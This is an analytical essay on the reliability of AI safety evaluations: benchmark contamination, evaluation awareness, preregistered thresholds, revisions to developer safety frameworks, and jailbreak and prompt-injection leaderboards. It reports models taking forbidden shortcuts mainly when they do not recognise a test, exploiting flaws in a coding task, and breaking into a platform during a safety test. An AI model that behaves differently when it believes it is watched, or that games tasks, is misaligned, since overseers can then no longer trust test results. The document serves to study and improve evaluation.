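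### Why a frozen public test gets worse with age

If the items of a frozen test are public, people copy them, discuss them and build training sets from them. Each new model learns from a later collection of text, which can include this material. The harness itself hasn't changed, so its hashes still match.

A simple model shows what this can do to a score. Let p be the refusal rate on requests the model has not seen, and c the share of test items that it has trained on and always refuses. Its score is then

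c + (1 − c)p.

Suppose p stays at 91% from one release to the next, and between releases each remaining item has a 10% chance of entering the training data for good. After t releases, c is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. By the fourth release, 34% of the items have leaked and the score is 94.1%, above the 94% threshold. By the fifth it is 94.7%, although the model's response to new requests hasn't improved.

In the formula that splits a change in score into its causes, a gain from contamination counts as a change in the system, not in the harness. Rerunning the older model doesn't expose the gain, because that model never saw the items. Contamination therefore biases comparisons between older and newer models in favour of the newer ones, and people keep a test frozen to make those comparisons.

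A developer that knows which items have leaked can report the score on the rest, though these may be easier or harder. Evaluators can also write 1,000 requests at once, publish a random half and keep the other half private. Because the split is random, the halves should differ in difficulty only by chance, which avoids the main weakness of a matching set written afterwards. If the scores later diverge by more than chance would explain, the public half has leaked or developers have tuned against it.

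Xiao takes a more modest approach with the 68 frozen office tasks. The benchmark's rules call for releasing material in stages, labelling how exposed it has been and keeping a record of what has been retired. These rules let a reader see, for example, that a score came from items that had been public for a year, though Xiao doesn't claim that they prevent leaks.

### What private items cost

Evaluators can also keep test items out of training data. OpenAI now invests in private benchmarks such as GDPval, for which experts in various occupations write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. The company calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

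Besides being expensive, private items get less scrutiny. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, the tests and the original fixes, and anyone who doubts the audit can look them up. Liu's audit of two agent leaderboards also depended on published records. If the 82 unfair tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that models had stopped improving, and might have concluded that the models had reached their limit. Other laboratories also can't repeat a private test. The owner could give independent reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement and publish items after retiring them. Outsiders could then check old results, but they would still have to trust the owner about current ones.

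One compromise is to publish the items in an encrypted file and give the password separately, so that anyone can run the test but automatic crawlers collect only unreadable data. Putting a password on the web page gives similar protection against crawlers that respect it. Anthropic states that its crawler doesn't open pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. Encryption does little beyond preventing accidental collection. A single user can undo it by posting the decrypted items elsewhere, and a developer who wants to train on the test can use the password.

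An outside custodian can hold the items and run the test for the developer. This gives stronger protection, especially if the custodian uses each set for only one decision, like the sealed sets described earlier. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives all 500 requests in readable form and could store them. The custodian therefore needs either an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the requests or a copy of the model to run on its own machines, which many developers would be reluctant to hand over. The public also has to trust that the custodian is competent, and custody doesn't fix a bad judge model or an unfair item.

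Given these drawbacks, it makes sense to use both kinds of test. A public set lets people find faults in the method, and a private set built by the same method can support the release decision. A fault found in the public set is probably present in the private set too, so the private set also benefits somewhat from public scrutiny.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may not treat test items as real requests even if they were kept out of its training data. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Contamination can contribute to it, because a model that has trained on a benchmark's web page may associate the benchmark's requests with testing. An item's style can also contribute. For example, a scenario about a fictional company with one conveniently unguarded password looks like a test even to a model that has never seen it.

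Suppose a model recognises 40% of the harmful requests in a test as test items and takes the rest for real requests. If it refuses 99.5% of those it recognises and 92% of the others, it scores 95%. It also scores 95% if it refuses 90.5% of those it recognises and 98% of the others. In real use, where it presumably has less reason to suspect a test, its refusal rate would be near 92% in the first case and near 98% in the second, even though the test score is the same.

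There is some evidence that recognising a test can make models behave either better or worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, describe how models that detect a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* cites one result of each kind. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it took more unethical actions when it believed the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise.

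The 43% figure given earlier for Claude Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit that scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, according to cheema's account of the model's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice or action. A score from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak, or that the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

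The figure is the share of audit scenarios in which the judge found that recognising the test affected the model's choice. The model may have recognised considerably more tests, because recognition that changed nothing scored 5 or less and wasn't counted. The figure also doesn't show how often recognition improved the model's behaviour, since the choice could have been good, bad or trivial. It depends on the judge reading the evidence correctly, and it doesn't cover ordinary use. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Measuring how far Mythos 5.2 departs from that requires comparing its behaviour with and without the awareness.

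*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that attempted a comparison of this kind. It used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the experiment and the 43% figure concern the same model.

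The experiment used a single honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Announcing that the task is a test also gives the model a much stronger cue than those it would normally have to infer this from. Still, the drop from 34% to 7% is large, and another result supports it. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts on most of peralice's own honeypots, but it did exploit flaws in a Terminal-Bench 4.0 coding task that was not designed as a honeypot. Its good record on the honeypots may partly reflect an ability to spot them.

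Removing signs of evaluation awareness from the training data may not stop a model from learning to recognize tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a small training run in which the researchers first discarded every transcript that showed awareness, but awareness still rose during training. Hobbhahn expects the same for anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its performance on tasks.

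A frozen test is especially exposed to this because its scenarios keep the same style while models get better at recognising it. Evaluators can reword the scenarios to look more like real traffic, but each rewording creates a new version of the test. They can also run the test twice, once as written and once with an added line saying that it is a test. A large difference, like Fable 5.2's, means that the score depends heavily on whether the model takes the situation to be a test. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the added line gives no new information to a model that had already recognised the test.

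## Fixing decision thresholds before seeing results

A developer that chooses the pass mark after seeing the score can make a bad decision even if the harness is frozen, its items are secret and the model takes them for real requests. Suppose the developer has a limit of about 5% in mind, and 14 of 200 simulated attackers (7%) get prohibited help from its chatbot. The developer now argues that some of the successful attacks were unrealistic, that its previous model did worse and that 7% is still low. All of this may be true, but the developer would be unlikely to have looked for reasons to be stricter if only nine attacks (4.5%) had succeeded.

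Evaluators can prevent this with an advance commitment, a record made before the run of how its result will lead to a decision. It covers five things:

- the metric, such as the share of attacks that succeed according to a named version of the harness
- the threshold
- the treatment of borderline results, including whether they lead to a retest
- the number of attempts
- the action that follows from each possible result, such as releasing the model or adding a filter

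Scientists call the same practice preregistration. A published hash can prove that the record existed before the run.

### What a movable pass mark does to the odds

Suppose the limit is 5%, so the chatbot passes if at most 10 of the 200 attacks succeed, and suppose its true rate is 7%. If the attacks are independent draws from the population of possible attacks, the chance that it passes anyway is

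P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(200, k) · 0.07ᵏ · 0.93²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 10,

which is about 17%. Other rules give this unsafe chatbot much better odds:

| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One test, limit of 5% | 17% |
| Best of five independent tests, limit of 5% | 60% |
| One test, limit raised to 7% afterwards | 57% |
| Best of five independent tests, limit raised to 7% afterwards | 99% |

The five tests are independent only if each uses new attacks. Five runs on the same attacks would give more similar results, so the developer would benefit less from luck. But any tuning between runs would add adaptive overfitting.

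The third row is the same whether the developer raises the limit in every case or only after failing at 5%, because a chatbot that passes at 5% also passes at 7%. A developer that announces a limit of 5% but is willing to accept 7% when necessary has therefore had a limit of 7% all along, while its readers believe the limit is 5%.

Even if the developer runs the test only once, an unsafe chatbot passes one time in six. The developer could allow at most 7 successful attacks, which would cut that chance to about 3%. But a much safer chatbot, with a true attack success rate of 3%, would then pass only 75% of the time instead of 96%.

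A rule for borderline results can recover most of this loss. Suppose that under the plan, a chatbot passes with at most 7 successful attacks, fails with 11 or more, and otherwise gets one retest on 200 new attacks, again with a limit of 7. The unsafe chatbot still passes only about 3% of the time, and the safer one now passes 91% of the time. Retesting does little harm here because the plan allows it only once, after 8 to 10 successful attacks, and with the stricter limit of 7, whereas a developer without such a plan could retest whenever it disliked a result.

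### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has long faced this problem. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes, and the drug may look good on one of them by chance. When researchers register a trial in a public registry, they name its primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment, before they have results. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

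*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did.

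The difference is far too large to be chance, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary treatment of heart disease improved greatly over those decades, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit. Earlier trials may also have tested the most promising ideas first, and standards for running trials rose in other ways. Registration requirements took effect gradually, so 2000 is only a rough dividing line. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and co-sponsorship by industry was unrelated to the results.

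One finding does suggest that registration contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate. But the study covered 55 trials and had no control group, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall registration caused.

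Registering a trial doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%) reported a primary outcome different from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the switch in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them and found that 58 had misreported outcomes badly enough to need a correction. They sent a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

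A public record makes switching detectable, but somebody still has to compare the record with the report and get any discrepancy published. AI developers usually release safety results themselves, without a journal that could demand a correction. They can also rerun a test in hours, whereas a heart trial takes years, so they have more chances to pick a favourable result.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

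Developers' safety frameworks are the closest thing AI has to a trial registry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework that identifies the capabilities the company thinks call for stronger safeguards. Its changelog goes back to 2023, so outsiders can see how its thresholds have changed. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has the most complicated history.

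Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain.

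Anthropic reached this definition in five steps:

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the ability to evaluate risks |
| March 2025 | Splits it into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
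| February 2026 | Describes acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Specifies double the progress in capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress is constant or slowing | The trend might then simply continue instead of accelerating |

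The reasons are sensible, and Anthropic disclosed every change, but it was less clear about how much the April change mattered. On its updates page, Anthropic called the change minor and said it did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. By July, Anthropic had also removed the 2018–2024 baseline from the definition. Outsiders can look up progress in a named period more easily than they can decide when AI's contribution to research became "significant".

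The July change deserves the most scrutiny because of its timing. It makes the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the reference date of Anthropic's next risk assessment. By then, nearly all the progress that the assessment would measure had taken place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new wording among the changes since the previous report. None of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording to stay below the threshold. Finding out whether the change made a difference would require applying the April and July wordings to the same data.

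thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is sceptical of such revisions in general. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to change the threshold, and so no longer takes these documents literally. A second criticism concerns biological weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic revised that threshold to cover AI that can substitute for scarce human experts, in order to track the threat more closely. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a new weapon.

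### A measurement close to the line

The evidence on acceleration has been hard to interpret from the start. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

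By August the estimates were close to the threshold of 2. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

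METR also made its own estimate for October, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Brinsa reports that scores on the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow stretch before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger than it was.

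Anthropic's definition doesn't settle how to treat such a result. A result of 1.9 falls short if the central estimate has to reach 2, and falls well short if the whole interval has to lie above 2. It crosses the threshold if the interval only has to include 2, which is the rule a cautious developer would choose for a threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic states in the policy that it can't yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it left the index, the baseline period and the rule for uncertain estimates to judgement.

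Informed readers therefore disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had seen only its public version. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces Anthropic's statements through three versions of its stock offering prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had crossed the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not cross the threshold,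 though it called the assessment uncertain.

The July wording already covered acceleration that Anthropic "expects", so the November announcement did not change the threshold. There is good reason to include expected acceleration, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and a developer that waits for them may act too late.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's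 judgement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the companies it works with give it free access to their models. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic's public account is some evidence of independence.

### Changing what a threshold triggers

A developer can keep a threshold fixed but change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was described by the company as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That version also made a small change to the security standard for the next level of capability, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic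 reasoned that few employees could do this and that the threats in question didn't depend on it. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated the standard for a new model eight days later. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening a requirement just before it applied.

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For accelerated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these as goals to pursue. Anthropic says that falling short of them would reflect poorly on the company, which is a weaker consequence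 than stopping.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it said, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule before the rule forced a pause. But two weeks earlier it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so this difficulty was probably not the main cause. Critics objected that people had relied on the original promise and that abandoning it would make later agreements among developers and governments harder to trust.

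The new policy still requires delay in some cases. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

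OpenAI had introduced a condition of this kind in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, establish that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

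Both companies wrote these conditions down in advance, which is better than inventing an exception when a competitor appears. It is less clear whether the conditions would constrain the companies, because each decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is "clear" or the risks have "really changed". If several developers have such clauses, one careless release could give all the others a reason to lower their requirements, and each reduction could then justify the next. OpenAI's last condition limits this by requiring OpenAI to keep its requirements above the careless developer's, but it sets no fixed minimum.

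The same update shows why a complete changelog matters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had reduced its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models but left this out of its published list of changes.

### The argument for fixed thresholds

The case for holding a threshold fixed once results are in can be set out in five premises:

1. A threshold protects people only if it sometimes makes a developer do something costly, such as postpone a release.
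2. A developer that has just missed a threshold has strong reasons to want a different one.
3. Once people know the result, they can nearly always find a respectable reason to change the metric, the limit or the consequence.
4. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer would have accepted the same reason if the result had been favourable.
5. Changes made for convenience do more harm than occasionally acting on a badly chosen threshold.

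The first premise is nearly true by definition for a release decision. It is less true of a threshold that serves mainly as an alarm, such as Anthropic's, because an alarm is useful if it gets people's attention, even when it doesn't stop anything.

Anthropic's November announcement is only weak evidence against the second, even though the company declared a worrying threshold crossed while it was preparing to sell shares. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties, and the declaration didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The announcement suggests that developers report crossings more readily when the consequences are milder, which is an argument for moderate consequences that a developer will actually carry out.

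The clinical evidence supports the third premise. Medical researchers also have reputations to protect, and where the effect of switching an outcome was clear, the switch nearly always helped them. The fourth premise is true as long as the developer publishes only the final verdict. If the developer publishes its result under both the old and new rules, readers can see whether the change altered the decision.

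The argument relies most on the fifth premise, which is also the hardest to establish. Whether that premise holds depends on how badly chosen the early thresholds are.

### When early thresholds are wrong

Thresholds fixed in advance can be quite bad. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company concluded that this level didn't warrant stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that prompts further tests instead. It also stopped using prespecified tests, because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed often. Had it kept every rule from 2023, it might have spent effort on safeguards it didn't need while testing for dangerous abilities with outdated methods.

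Rigid rules can also make testing worse. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but fixed thresholds are meant to stop developers from loosening a rule after they miss it. An outsider can't reliably tell from this one case whether Anthropic changed the deadline to improve testing or because it had missed it.

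These examples are a good argument against keeping a threshold forever. They don't justify changing it for a result that is already known. A developer can correct a bad threshold openly and for future runs only:

1. It applies the old rule to the current result and publishes the outcome.
2. It takes the action it promised, or states publicly that it is departing from the promise and why.
3. It publishes the new rule before anyone has seen results for the models it will cover.
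4. It reports the next few results under both rules.

Only changes that loosen a rule should be restricted to future runs. A developer that discovers a limit is too lax should tighten it at once, because waiting for the next model would expose people to a known danger. Developers have little to gain from tightening a rule dishonestly, except perhaps to hinder a competitor that has adopted the same rule.

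Anthropic's process for changing the policy meets the requirement of openness but not the restriction to future runs. The board approves changes after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of differences. But it may publish a version on the day it takes effect, and the rules don't prevent that version from applying to models the company has already tested.

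That restriction is harder to apply to a threshold like accelerated research, which depends on a continuous trend instead of a single test. The developer always has some idea of how the trend is going. It could still fix the wording at the start of each reporting period and keep it until the period ends. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so under this rule the July wording would first have applied in the report after August's, a delay of at most half a year.

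The most difficult case is a threshold that commits the developer to something extreme, such as halting all development, when the developer has come to believe that halting would do harm. No record made in advance can force the developer to stop, and it might even be right to continue. It could redefine the threshold first, in which case the public record would show that the model passed. Or it could leave the threshold in place and depart from the rule, so that the record shows that the model crossed the threshold and the developer went ahead anyway, for stated reasons that others can dispute.

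## When the threats change and the test does not

A developer can freeze its harness, keep the items secret and stick to its threshold, and still rely on a test that misses the main dangers. Suppose someone wrote the test's 500 harmful requests in September 2024, when most AI products were chatbots, and the developer now sells an agent that reads email and browses the web. The agent refuses 95% of the requests, just as the chatbot did. That score doesn't show whether a malicious web page could take control of the agent.

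The two scores are comparable, because the same harness produced both. The newer one is less relevant, because the requests now cover a smaller share of what could go wrong. This loss of relevance is the basis of the main argument against freezing:

1. A frozen test measures resistance to the threats its authors knew about when they wrote it.
2. Attackers, their tools and the uses of AI change.
3. An unchanged score therefore reveals less and less about present risk.

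Some researchers conclude that fixed tests are the wrong way to judge defences. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends measuring defences continuously against attackers who adapt.

### Tests of known threats

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people understood the risks in question:

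| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using triggers chosen in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of risks that people partly understand | 33 |
| Well-documented machine learning problems that safety tests usually ignore, such as failures on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Risks that nobody has anticipated | 2 |

The review's 81% figure shows that most safety benchmarks can't reveal a danger their creators didn't think of. It isn't the share of benchmarks that are frozen, since maintainers can add new risks to a test for known risks every month. The review also counted benchmarks, not how often developers use them, so one widely used open-ended test could matter more than fifty obscure fixed ones.

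Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Refusal tests don't cover attacks like this one, which no user requested.

### What has changed since 2024

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, has seen the second premise in its own work. It runs the Arena, a public platform where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the Arena opened in September 2024, most of its targets were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually defeat even the best-defended ones within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break, and the targets are now mostly agents. In October 2026, Gray Swan rebuilt the platform and opened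 a $300,000 contest about instructions that attackers hide in material an agent will read. Taking part now requires more technical skill, and the company's chief executive says fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

Old threats have not disappeared, however. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with attacks built mostly from publicly known techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that two could be broken cheaply and reliably. The researchers adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. Test items may therefore go out of date sooner than the techniques behind them.

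A bad score on an old test remains informative because it shows that the model is still vulnerable to an attack anyone can look up, but a good score becomes less reassuring as new threats appear. Fixed sets of attacks also make defences look stronger than they are against attackers who adapt, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found.

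### How much relevance a score can lose

Let w be the share of present-day harmful requests that resemble the test items, r the refusal rate on those and u the unknown refusal rate on the rest. The overall refusal rate is

wr + (1 − w)u.

Suppose the test score is 95% and 90% of requests are of the kind the test originally covered. The overall rate must then lie between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on the rate for the other requests. If the original kind falls to 50% of requests, the overall rate can be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. The test score is still correct for the original kind of request, but the overall rate is much less certain.

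Evaluators can restore some of a test's relevance without changing its items. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse in each category by how common that category is in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. The model would therefore comply with about one self-harm request and seven hateful ones in every 100,000 requests of all kinds. An evaluator could keep the test frozen and update the category frequencies each year. This works only for categories the test already includes, and the mix of ordinary conversations may differ greatly from what determined attackers ask.

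A frozen test can also come to overstate the danger. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) had AI agents attack simulated computer networks. The agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on networks that didn't respond, and 0% to 55% of the time when other AI agents defended the networks. If real networks come to use such defenders, a test without them will make attacks look more likely to succeed than they are. The experiment doesn't measure how many networks have them today.

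### When a fixed setup hides what a model can do

A test of dangerous capabilities can become outdated even if the threat and the tasks stay the same. The harness sets the model's tools and budget, while people outside the laboratory keep getting better tools and larger budgets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which replaces the earlier steps of a long run with a summary so that the model can keep working. A harness frozen without this feature would have understated GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

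Similarly, a test frozen at a small token budget can understate capability by more with each generation of models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by UK AISI, tested six models from three successive generations on five benchmarks with the same harness. It raised the token limits to between ten and a thousand times the usual ones and let the models submit repeated answers. It also reanalysed UK AISI's earlier hacking tests. The benefit of the extra budget varied widely between benchmarks, but newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets.

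A test with a small token budget can miss a substantial part of what models can do. UK AISI reports that, in its set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no levelling off observed.

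If performance rises in this way, the token budget affects comparisons between models as well as their scores. Suppose an old model solves 30% of tasks with one million tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while a new one solves 35% and gains 10 points. At 100 million tokens, they solve 40% and 55%. A test frozen at one million tokens would show a 5-point improvement, while a well-funded attacker using 100 million would get a 15-point improvement.

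Larger budgets don't always give a more realistic result. In one version of the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and the model could keep trying until it succeeded. This is reasonable for hacking, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but less so for making a biological weapon, where checking a step may take weeks in a laboratory. The study also included a version without this feedback.

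McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of token budgets and comparing model generations at the same budget. An evaluator could freeze three budgets, say 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, and add a larger one when attackers can afford it. Results at the original budgets would stay comparable, and the new budget would keep the test relevant.

Whether to freeze the setup depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. OpenAI recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets for comparing models, but the strongest credible setup for finding out what a model can do. It cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as a case where a fixed setup is appropriate. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to different software, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of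 its models in Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI can update Codex, so evaluators who want to compare results over time need to record which version they used.

A fixed test can also become too easy. UK AISI tracks hacking ability with tasks that would take a person up to 12 hours, and it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks even with that limit. Their scores can still be compared with those of earlier models, but the test can't measure how much further their abilities extend.

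### What three current evaluators keep fixed

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* combines frozen tests with a changing supply of attacks. It publishes results for 78 models on up to 17 benchmarks, whose items are private. The items can stay fixed within one version of a benchmark while the models change. The attacks have come from 19 public contests so far, and the company can add new ones in a new version. Its benchmark for instructions hidden in the material an agent reads is already at version 2.0.

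The contests are a poor measure of progress because a later one could attract more skilled people and produce higher rates for the same models. In the contest held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's rules in 2.8% of them. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models were anonymous, which makes the ranking fairer. Even a low rate per attempt offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the weakest model within 6 attempts and the strongest within about 230. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, so it has business ties to some of the companies it ranks.

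FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend. Version 1.0 of its test keeps 1,500 attacks, 360 harmful requests in five areas and the rule for success fixed. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of the attacks at random from a very large number of combinations, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

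In the simplest version of the estimate, trying one random attack costs c dollars, a share q of attacks are universal jailbreaks, and finding one costs c/q on average. The published formula also corrects for duplicate attacks. The estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack qualified against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. After 1,000 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is still 0.3%, so FAR.AI can give only a minimum cost for these two models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts that cost at more than $14,000 and cautions that passing the test does not establish that a model is safe.

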